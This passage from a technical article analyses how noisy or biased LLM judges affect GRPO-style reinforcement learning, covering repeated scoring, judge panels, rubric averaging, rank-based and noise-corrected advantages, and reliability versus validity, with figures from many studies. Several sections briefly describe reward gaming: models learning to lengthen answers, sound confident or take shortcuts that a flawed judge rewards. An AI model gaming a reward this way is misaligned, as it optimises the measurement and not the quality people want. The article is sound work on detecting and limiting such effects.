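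Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues keep the division but add a second advantage that compares each reward with a fixed value of 0.5, so that groups with tied scores still produce an update. They also cap the size of both advantages. They train small models to follow several instructions at once, such as avoiding certain words and ending with a set phrase, and the reward is the share of instructions that an answer follows. The share of prompts on which the models followed every instruction rose by up to five percentage points when they combined these changes with more varied sampling. But their rewards came from exact checks. With a prompted judge, a fixed reference value would make leniency matter again, because training would reinforce every answer if the judge gave them all 0.9.

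Scoring the same rollouts again can help a developer choose between dividing by the group's standard deviation and using a batch-wide scale. If judge noise is about the same on every prompt but the signal is much smaller on some, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to noise on those prompts, and the batch-wide scale is safer. If signal and noise rise and fall together across prompts, the judge is probably using a wider or narrower part of its scale, and the division corrects for that.

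## Reducing judge noise with repeated calls, panels and changed estimators

A developer can reduce the effect of judge noise by averaging several scores for each rollout or by changing the formula that turns scores into advantages. Averaging requires more judge calls, while changing the formula adds almost no computation but works only if its assumptions about the judge's errors are correct.

### Averaging repeated calls

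Suppose a developer scores each rollout m times with the same judge and trains on the mean, which divides the noise variance by m and leaves the within-group signal unchanged. If a single call has reliability R, the signal is a share R of the single-call variance and the noise is 1 − R. The reliability of the mean is therefore

$$R_m=\frac{R}{R+(1-R)/m}=\frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions to it.

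| Reliability of one call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With four calls, the reliability of the judge in the earlier example, which has equal signal and noise, rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Under GRPO, its expected advantages rise from 71% to 89% of the size a noiseless judge would give. Further gains take many more calls, with nine needed to reach 0.90 and 19 to reach 0.95.

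The mean of repeated scores usually keeps more information than a majority vote. Suppose a judge gives one rollout a 7 on 60% of calls and an 8 on the rest, and gives another a 7 every time. The means approach 7.4 and 7.0, but the most common score is 7 for both. A majority vote is safer if the judge occasionally gives a score far from its usual one.

When all the rollouts in a group are equally good, averaging judge scores makes the errors smaller but doesn't shrink the GRPO advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, which shrinks along with the errors. Averaging does shrink these advantages if GRPO's group scale is replaced with a batch-wide one.

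### More calls or more rollouts

A training update is imprecise partly because the judge is noisy and partly because the model happened to sample these rollouts and not others. Scoring a rollout again reduces only the first problem, whereas sampling another rollout reduces both. For n rollouts scored m times each, the variance of the average update is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/m}{n}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n\,R_m}$$

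so nR_m is the number of perfectly scored rollouts that would give an equally precise update. (This assumes independent rollouts and groups that aren't very small.) With 1,024 calls and a reliability of 0.50, scoring 1,024 rollouts once is worth 512 perfectly scored rollouts. Scoring 512 rollouts twice is worth 341, and scoring 256 rollouts four times is worth 205. If judge calls are the only cost, a developer should therefore score each rollout once, however noisy the judge is.

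Rollouts also cost something to generate and train on. If that cost is c_g per rollout and a judge call costs c_j, the best number of calls minimises (c_g + m c_j)(σₜ² + σₑ²/m), which gives

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_j}}$$

At an SNR of 1, one judge call per rollout is best if a rollout and a call cost the same. If the rollout is a long agent run that costs 16 times as much as a call, four calls are best and yield 36% more effective rollouts than one call for the same money. Repeated scoring also makes sense when the number of rollouts is fixed, for example by a shortage of machines to run the agents.

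The developer also has to decide whether to draw extra rollouts from the same prompts or new ones. Subtracting the group's mean loses about one rollout's worth of information per group, so 1,024 rollouts provide about 896 independent comparisons when split into 128 groups of eight, and about 960 when split into 64 groups of sixteen. The larger groups provide only 7% more comparisons and halve the number of prompts, so once groups have about eight rollouts, it is usually better to add new prompts.

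Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, tested repeated calls in training. Their judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored answers from 1 to 10. They had it score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts and repeated the scoring sixteen times. The median Kendall's W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.59 between two scorings. If that is roughly the judge's reliability, sixteen calls should raise it to about 0.96.

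They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 8, 16 and 32 calls per rollout, using the most common score as the reward. They used MaxRL, an algorithm similar to GRPO that divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. With one call, the trained model beat its starting version in 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. This rose to 54.6% with 16 calls, the best result, and was slightly lower with 32. By the formula above, 16 calls multiply the effective number of rollouts by only about 1.6, so a small gain is not surprising.

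Changing this judge's instructions might have reduced some of its noise with less compute. The scores for some answers had a standard deviation of about 4.5, which on this scale means they split about evenly between the two ends. The judge was instructed to give the lowest score to an answer that broke any of five requirements, so one uncertain decision could move an answer from the top of the scale to the bottom.

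### Panels of different judges

Instead of calling one judge several times, a developer can average the scores of several models. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, consider N judges with the same error variance σ², where the errors of any two have correlation γ. The variance of the panel's average error is

$$\frac{1+(N-1)\gamma}{N}\,\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}\qquad\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

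N_eff is the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel. It cannot exceed 1/γ. If γ is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2.

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, which humans rated, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. If γ takes these values, a panel can have at most about 2.0 effective judges on the HelpSteer datasets and 1.4 on UltraFeedback.

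These limits are probably too low, because they were calculated from correlations between the judges' scores, while the formula uses the correlation between their errors, γ. If each judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance as the true quality, the scores correlate at 0.5, but γ is zero and the panel has no limit.

Two other results support small panels. Acharya and colleagues also recorded whether each judge came within a set distance of the reference rating, and these outcomes correlated between judges at 0.45 to 0.53. Mistakes in the reference would inflate that figure too, since they make all the judges appear to miss together. A panel's typical error also fell sharply between one judge and three, but a fourth made little difference. The relevant γ for training is the correlation between errors after subtracting each judge's mean for the group,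 and none of these pooled figures measures it.

A panel can still be better than repeated calls to one judge, because each call repeats that judge's consistent mistakes. Suppose each judge's consistent mistakes and random noise both have a variance of 0.01. Averaging four calls to one judge leaves an error variance of 0.0125, while averaging one call to each of four judges whose consistent mistakes correlate at 0.6 leaves 0.0095.

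This calculation assumes equally good judges. If the errors of two judges correlate at 0.5, their average is more accurate than the better judge alone only if the worse judge's error variance is less than about 1.7 times the better judge's.

#### Failed calls

Panels also need protection from judges that return malformed replies, which many pipelines record as a score of zero. These failures affected 0.6% of calls on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time. Taking the median instead of the mean reduces the effect of a false zero. If three judges give 8, 7 and a false 0, the mean is 5 and the median is 7.

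ROPOLL therefore replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score per rollout, this is the ordinary median. When the researchers replaced 30% of the scores on HelpSteer 2 with random extremes, the typical error for a panel of three small judges was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Without the corrupted scores, the geometric median did worse than the mean, by at most 6.4%. In training, a developer can repeat a call that returns a malformed reply, so the median is most useful against failures that look like valid scores.

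### Averaging over rubric criteria

A rubric score is an average too, so the same reasoning applies to it. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientific documents, with a judge that scored each answer on five to ten weighted criteria. If the errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the error in the total has variance τ²/M_eff, where

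$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

and w_j is the weight of criterion j. Five equal weights give an effective number of 5, but weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give only 2.8.

Bhattarai and colleagues caution that correlated errors don't average away. If the errors on any two criteria have correlation γ, the error variance becomes

$$\tau^2\left[\gamma+\frac{1-\gamma}{M_{\text{eff}}}\right]$$

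so the effective number is again limited to 1/γ. With γ at 0.3, eight equal criteria are worth 2.6. Correlated errors are likely when a single call scores every criterion, because a judge that misreads the answer will get several of them wrong.

Unlike repeated calls, averaging over criteria can shrink the signal as well as the noise, because a rollout that is strong on one criterion may be weak on another. For M equally weighted criteria whose true scores correlate at ρ among the rollouts of a prompt,

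$$\text{SNR}^2_{\text{total}}=\text{SNR}^2_{\text{one criterion}}\times\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{1+(M-1)\gamma}$$

Take eight criteria that each have an SNR of 1, and so a reliability of 0.50:

| Correlation of true scores, ρ | Correlation of errors, γ | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

Adding criteria therefore makes the total score more reliable only if the qualities they measure are more strongly correlated than the judge's errors in scoring them. A developer may still want unrelated criteria because they cover more of what matters.

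### Weighting by confidence and dropping disagreements

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to get more from a panel of two judges than a plain average gives. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions with GRPO and groups of eight. Each judge rated an answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Their method works as follows:

1. For each judge, read the probabilities it assigns to the five possible ratings, and compute the expected rating E and the variance V.
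2. Give each judge the weight 1/(1 + V) and take the weighted average of the expected ratings as the reward.
3. If the two judges differ by more than a threshold, such as 30% of the scale (1.2 points), replace the reward with the average of the group's remaining rewards. The rollout's advantage is then zero.

For example, a judge that puts 90% probability on a 4 and 10% on a 5 has an expected rating of 4.1 and a weight of 0.92. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an expected rating of 3 and a weight of 0.5. The reward is the weighted average, 3.71 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

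The first step alone removes most of the sampling noise. Because these judges write nothing before the rating, the expected rating from one call equals the average over an unlimited number of calls. Not every provider makes the expected rating available, and the scores of a judge that reasons first would still vary with its reasoning.

The main results are on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations:

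| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average, dropping disagreements | 0.295 |

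The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone, as can happen when one judge is much weaker. The full method did best, and still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another family, regraded the answers. It also beat training with GPT-4o as the only judge, which scored 0.335 and cost about four times as much in judge calls.

However, some of the differences look too large for the changes in method. With Gemini and DeepSeek on a subset of 1,000 prompts, dropping 2% of rollouts lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, dropping 5% raised it to 0.330, and dropping 9% gave 0.301. Replacing the weight 1/(1 + V) with the probability of the most likely rating, a closely related quantity, cut the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below that of the untrained model. Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of this. The HealthBench confidence intervals don't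 include that variation because they come from resampling test prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Liu and colleagues trained with five seeds. The method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not significant.

Dropping rollouts on which the judges disagree assumes that disagreement means the scores are unreliable. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating for 99.6% of the dropped rollouts, so the disagreement came mostly from its leniency rather than random noise. GRPO would have cancelled a constant difference in leniency. A filter that first subtracted each judge's group mean would drop only the rollouts on which the judges disagree about how they compare with the rest of the group.

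The leniency wasn't always constant, though. On an ethics question, one answer contradicted an essential item in the rubric, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping that answer stops training from rewarding the mistake, but also from penalising it. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove cases where only one judge detects a safety problem.

### Limiting the effect of extreme scores

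One badly wrong score can distort a whole group. Suppose four of eight rollouts deserve an 8 and four deserve a 7, but the judge gives one of the 7s a 1. With correct scores, GRPO's advantages for the 8s and the 7s differ by 2. The mistake makes the standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, much larger, so the difference between the 8s and the other three 7s shrinks to 0.45.

The method in *ODRPO* replaces each whole-number score with a series of pass-or-fail tests. A rollout passes test k if its score is at least k. The training code computes a GRPO advantage for each test separately and adds them up:

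$$A_i=\sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\qquad\qquad w_k=\sqrt{k}\,\bigl(0.1+4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\bigr)$$

Here r_i^(k) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, μ_k is the share of the group that passes, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the results. The Gini weights w_k are higher for tests that about half the group passes. A variant, Gini-Median, also reduces the weight of tests below the group's median score. The code then normalises the advantages over the whole batch.

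In the example, the mistaken score doesn't affect the test for an 8, so that test still separates the 8s from the 7s by 2 before weighting. But the mis-scored rollout fails six other tests that all the other rollouts pass. Under GRPO, it is 6 times as far from the 7s as the 8s are. The ratio is 9 under an unweighted version of the new method, 3.3 with Gini weights and under 2 with Gini-Median weights. The protection against extreme scores therefore comes from the weights, not from splitting the score.

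Patel and colleagues compared the methods on factual grounding, chat and instruction following. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average over the three benchmarks was 0.469 for GRPO, 0.475 with Gini weights and 0.481 with Gini-Median weights. The unweighted version reached 0.478 even though it is more sensitive to extreme scores than GRPO in the example above, so it is doubtful that protection from such scores explains the gains. With MaxRL, the Gini-Median version had a win rate of 57.2% with one judge call per rollout, which was higher than ordinary MaxRL achieved with any number of calls.

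#### Using only the ranks

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the size of the score differences. The best rollout in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. The scores of 6, 2, 9 and 5 from the first worked example give advantages of +0.67, −2, +2 and −0.67.

No single score can dominate under this rule, however wrong it is, but near-ties matter more. The rollouts that scored 6 and 5 are now a third of the full range apart, compared with a seventh under GRPO, so misordering them does more harm. If the judge uses whole numbers, the developer would need to give tied rollouts the average of their ranks, because breaking ties arbitrarily would add noise that the judge did not produce.

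Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on summaries, chat and instruction following. GPT-5 then compared the outputs of models at the same training step. It chose the summaries of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on ranks in 52% to 61% of comparisons, and the summaries and chat responses of the smaller models trained on ranks in 46% to 62%. Training on ranks also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

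Part of that speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, the squared advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 in GRPO, and Choi and colleagues report that the model drifts from its starting point faster. Their rewards also came from learned reward models, which give the same response the same score on every call. The method assumes that the scorer ranks responses correctly and that only the gaps between scores are wrong. That is plausible for a reward model trained on comparisons, but random judge noise also corrupts the ranking.

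### Correcting for wrong verdicts

For right-or-wrong verdicts, a developer can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\delta_{FP}}{1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}}$$

On average, this gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it only shifts and rescales the reward, so GRPO's standardisation cancels it exactly.

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the shift still cancels but the scale remains. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. For AceMath-7B-RM, the estimated rates were 0.020 for false passes and 0.392 for false fails, which gives a factor of 1.7. The correction restores the average size of the update but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. A developer could get nearly the same effect by weakening the penalty for drifting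 from the reference model.

For GRPO, the paper also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. The estimate is the square root of

$$Z=\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\delta_{FN}(1-\delta_{FN})+(1-\bar r)\,\delta_{FP}(1-\delta_{FP})}{(1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP})^2}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward. If errors could explain all the variation in a group, Z can be negative, and the code replaces it with a small positive number. With AceMath's error rates, this happens when one answer in eight fails. Dividing by a very small number then gives that group enormous advantages, so the choice of minimum matters a great deal.

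The researchers estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training problems from GSM8K, a school-level maths dataset, after altering numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. Such errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. With AceMath as the scorer, the Dr. GRPO correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The GRPO version raised Qwen3-0.6B's from 72.4% to 75.2%, and from 76.5% to 79.1% with another reward model.

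They also tried GRPO with the corrected reward but the ordinary standard deviation. The correction cancels in this setup, so the results should match GRPO without it, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. Two equivalent methods therefore differed by more than the improvement credited to the full correction, so the GRPO gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

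#### Giving unbalanced groups less weight

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, take nearly the opposite approach to groups with only one pass or one fail. They assume that each verdict is wrong with the same probability p, whether the answer is right or wrong. If a share q of the group passes, they estimate the true share of correct answers as t = (q − p)/(1 − 2p), limited to between 0 and 1. They then multiply all the group's advantages by

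$$w=(1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This is the correlation between the observed and true verdicts, and it minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the true one. For a group of eight, the weights are:

| Passes out of 8 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |

With p at 0.15, the method ignores a single success among eight attempts. This makes sense if the success is probably a judging error, but it also discards real solutions to the hardest problems.

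Shen and colleagues trained three models on maths problems with known answers, so by noise they meant correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. They compared training results at several values of p rather than measuring it directly. With their method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 49.7% accuracy on four maths benchmarks, compared with 46.3% with GRPO and 47.3% with Dr. GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 56.0%, compared with 51.5% with GRPO. These figures average each run's three best checkpoints.

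When the researchers flipped 20% of verdicts at random, GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps, while the reweighted version kept improving. That much noise doesn't always stop learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports experiments with artificial verdict errors in which Qwen3-0.6B was trained with uncorrected Dr. GRPO. The model reached 74.3% on GSM8K with error-free verdicts, 65.9% when 20% of wrong answers passed and 30% of correct ones failed, and 48.4% when the verdicts were barely better than chance.

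## Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Repeated calls can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. A highly reliable judge may therefore have low validity, meaning that it doesn't order rollouts by the quality the developer cares about.

An extreme case is a judge that always prefers the longer answer. Suppose its score is the word count, and it scores four rollouts of one prompt:

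| Rollout | Words (the judge's score) | True quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | −1.34 |
| B | 200 | 9 | −0.45 |
| C | 300 | 3 | +0.45 |
| D | 400 | 7 | +1.34 |

The judge's scores have no noise, so the within-group reliability is 1, but their correlation with quality is zero. GRPO would push the model away from its best answer, B, and towards its worst, C. On prompts where short answers leave out necessary facts, the same judge would have some validity, at least until the model learned to include those facts.

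Current judges show little bias towards longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench with one set of pairwise instructions, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But it also found judges that were consistent and often wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, partly because it kept favouring answers in the same position. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct verdict, its kappa was only 0.289. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but had a kappa of 0.841.

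Paraphrasing a rollout tests whether a judge ignores irrelevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must also change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality in question. Judges that scored 0.945 for stability under irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. A developer can test for this by changing a safe dose in a medical answer to a fatal one, or deleting a key caveat from a memo, then checking that the score falls. The word-count judge would fail the dose test because the edit can leave the word count unchanged.

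### Random and repeated errors in training

Let R be the within-group reliability and v the correlation between a rollout's expected score and its true quality. Within a group, quality then accounts for a share v²R of the variance in single scores, repeated error for (1 − v²)R and noise for 1 − R. The correlation between a single score and quality is v√R. Two very different judges can have the same value:

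| | Judge with random errors | Judge with repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, R | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of expected score with quality, v | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Variance from quality | 45% | 45% |
| Variance from repeated error | 5% | 50% |
| Variance from noise | 50% | 5% |
| Correlation of one score with quality | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of the mean of 16 scores with quality | 0.92 | 0.69 |

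The first judge is probably better for a long training run, even though the second would look better if we compared them only by re-scoring. The first judge's errors push the model in a different direction in each group and largely cancel. Suppose a repeated error adds a push of 0.05 in the same direction in every group, while noise adds a random push with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 groups, the repeated error totals 5 and the noise about 10. After 10,000 groups, the totals are 500 and about 100.

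Some repeated errors are harmless. A judge may misread one unusual memo the same way on every call, so the error looks like signal when the memo is re-scored. If the judge makes no similar error on other prompts, the model being trained has no general habit to learn from it. The dangerous errors reward something the model can do on almost any prompt, such as adding a table or sounding confident. A fixed bonus for a table stops affecting training once every rollout has one, because it raises all their scores equally. A preference for length can keep affecting training, because an answer can always be longer.

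*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites experiments on random and systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues found that randomly corrupting up to 15% of verdicts lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse, depending on which answers the checker got wrong rather than on its overall error rate.

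### How noise limits measured agreement

To measure validity, a developer usually compares the judge with human ratings, which are also noisy. For each rollout, write the judge's score as t + e and the human rating as q + u, all measured from the group's mean. Here t is the judge's expected score, q is the true quality, and e and u are random errors. If the errors are independent of each other and of t and q, they don't affect the covariance between the score and the rating. They do increase both variances, from σₜ² to σₜ²/R_J for the judge and from σ_q² to σ_q²/R_H for the rating, where R_J and R_H are the two reliabilities. The observed correlation is therefore

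$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,q)}{\sqrt{(\sigma_t^2/R_J)(\sigma_q^2/R_H)}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J\,R_H}$$

This effect is called attenuation. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) traces the result to Charles Spearman in 1904. Because a true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √(R_J R_H).

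Human ratings can be noisy enough to make a good judge look poor. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of 140 samples of second-language speech. A single person's rating had a reliability of 0.371, while the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979. Suppose a judge has a reliability of 0.80 and a true correlation with fluency of 0.90:

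| Reference | Reliability of reference | Observed correlation | Highest possible for a noiseless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.371 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Average of 5 raters | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Average of 80 raters | 0.979 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A typical rater's own correlation with the consensus was only 0.62, so a developer with one rater per sample might be too quick to reject this judge for its correlation of 0.49.

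The limit is usually lower within prompt groups because rollouts of the same prompt differ less. If the variance in true fluency were a quarter as large within a group and the raters were equally noisy, a single rating would have a reliability of 0.13, and a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only 0.36. Label noise may therefore explain part of the gap between pooled and within-group correlations.

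The same thing happens with preference votes. If people choose the better of two answers 75% of the time, a judge does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 70% of pairs (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10).

Label noise also complicates comparisons between criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges correlated better with people on qualities where people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper concludes that the same qualities are hard for both judges and people. But noise in the human labels lowers the measured correlation, so this pattern would appear even if the judges were equally good at every quality.

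A developer who has several raters can estimate the limit from their ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does this in two ways. It correlates each rater with the average of the others, which shows how well a typical person would do. It also uses the reliability of the average rating to estimate how well an ideal model could do, which is a stricter standard.

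### When correcting for noise misleads

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_J R_H) estimates what the correlation would be without noise in either the judge's scores or the labels. GRPO trains on the judge's noisy scores, so the developer should usually remove only the noise in the labels, by dividing by √R_H. For the speech judge and a single rater, this gives a correlation of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, between one judge score and true fluency. The full correction gives 0.90, which the judge would reach only if the developer averaged the scores from a very large number of calls.

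The correction also fails when the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. Saccenti and colleagues show that a shared error adds to the covariance, so it can raise the observed correlation. Suppose quality contributes a variance of 1 to both the judge's scores and the human ratings, a shared liking for polished prose contributes 0.5, and independent noise contributes 0.5. The observed correlation is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The judge's scores and the human ratings also each have a reliability of 0.75, because the liking for polish repeats from call to call and from rater to rater. The corrected correlation is therefore 1, although the judge's expected score has a correlation of only 0.82 with quality.

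*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the same condition applies to right-or-wrong verdicts, where the judge's errors must be independent of the human errors once the truth is known. If all the judge's mistakes in the preference example fell on pairs that people also get wrong, agreement would rise from 70% to 85%, and a correction that assumes independence would give the judge an impossible accuracy of 120%. Such shared mistakes are plausible. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a scorer that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

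Even when the errors are independent, the correction is unstable if the reliabilities are low. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1. If both reliabilities are 0.3, the correction more than triples any sampling error in the observed correlation.

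A developer can also measure the wrong kind of reliability. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a standard coefficient that measures how consistently the items rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. The coefficient is low mainly because an answer that includes one fact doesn't necessarily include the others, which is a property of the answers, not of the judge. The judge's totals had a correlation of 0.921 with the correct totals. Correcting this for the judge's KR-20 would give 1.27, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

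Repeated mistakes can raise KR-20. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's measured error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered within answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.522.

### Errors shared within a group

Rule-based answer checkers are perfectly consistent but still make mistakes. A program that compares text will reject "0.5" every time if the answer key has "1/2". Since the answers in rollouts of one prompt often have the same form, the program may make the same mistake on several of them.

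Xin measured how strongly checking errors correlate within groups, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to problems from three maths datasets. Four programs checked the answers, ranging from one that required an exact text match to one that treated equivalent fractions, decimals and percentages as equal. The intraclass correlation was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.657. For the smaller model, the correlation was about zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

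Using the same formula as for a panel of judges, Xin calculates that eight verdicts with this correlation contain as much information as 1.70 independent ones. That equivalence holds for estimating an average, but GRPO cancels any error that affects a whole group equally. If a program rejects every correct answer to a problem because of its form, all eight answers fail and the group produces no update, which wastes the prompt but teaches the model nothing false. Training does harm when a group's correct answers take different forms and the program accepts only one, because it then rewards the form. When Xin recomputed the advantages with each program, switching from one to another changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. This figure can't include mistakes that all four programs share.

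Xin also warns that 0.530 is a marginal correlation, which pools prompts with different error rates. It could be high even if errors were independent within each prompt. Suppose a checker never errs on half the prompts and errs independently on 70% of answers to the other half. The pooled correlation would be 0.54, because a misjudged answer must come from the error-prone half, where other answers are likely to be misjudged too. Grouping the results by answer form only partly removes this effect. Xin calculated the correlation from the programs' verdicts without human labels, which makes it harder to separate the checkers' mistakes from the model's.

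### Agreement between judges

When a developer can't get good human labels, comparing several judges is a partial substitute, because different judges share only some of their consistent mistakes. Suppose that for each of two judges, the variance of scores within a group comes from four sources:

| Source | Share of variance | Same on repeated calls | Same for both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
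| Mistakes both judges make | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes only this judge makes | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Noise | 0.20 | No | No |

Two scorings by the same judge have a correlation of 0.80, and scores from the two judges have a correlation of 0.65, but only half of the variance in scores reflects quality. Agreement between judges is therefore a stricter test than re-scoring, but it can still overstate validity. The size of the overstatement depends on how similar the judges' mistakes are, and they may be very similar if the models were trained on much the same data.

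*EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges agreed when scoring a model that generates first-person videos of tasks such as pouring coffee. GPT-5.5, which supplied the training rewards, and two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B, each scored six videos for each of 50 conditions, using the same instructions and frames. The intraclass correlation was 0.60 for a single judge and 0.82 for the average of all three. All three picked the same best video in 81.4% of conditions, compared with under 3% expected by chance.

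The last figure is the most relevant to training because it compares only videos for the same condition. The 0.60 may understate how well the judges agree on order because it is an ICC(2,1), which treats differences in leniency as disagreement, and the training method removes those differences. Pearson correlations between pairs of judges ignore differences in leniency and were 0.74 to 0.81, but they pool all 300 videos, so differences between conditions may have raised them.

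Shen and colleagues also checked whether the reward was valid. It had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with average human ratings, but the human study compared videos from several generators, which are probably easier to rank than six videos from one. They tested the reward more directly with a fake video that only repeated a still image of the finished task. The video scored 0.82 for matching the target image, but the judge marked it down for showing no plausible sequence of actions. Its total reward was 0.44, well below the median of 0.68 for generated videos, so the reward discourages this particular shortcut.

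They then trained with different rewards and measured the results with DINO-Score, an image-similarity measure that wasn't part of the reward. The score was 58.92 before training, 61.25 after training with GPT-5.5 and 60.8 after training with Qwen3-VL. When they shuffled GPT-5.5's rewards at random among the videos, it was 58.47. The improvement therefore depended on which videos got the high rewards, and most of it didn't depend on mistakes unique to GPT-5.5.

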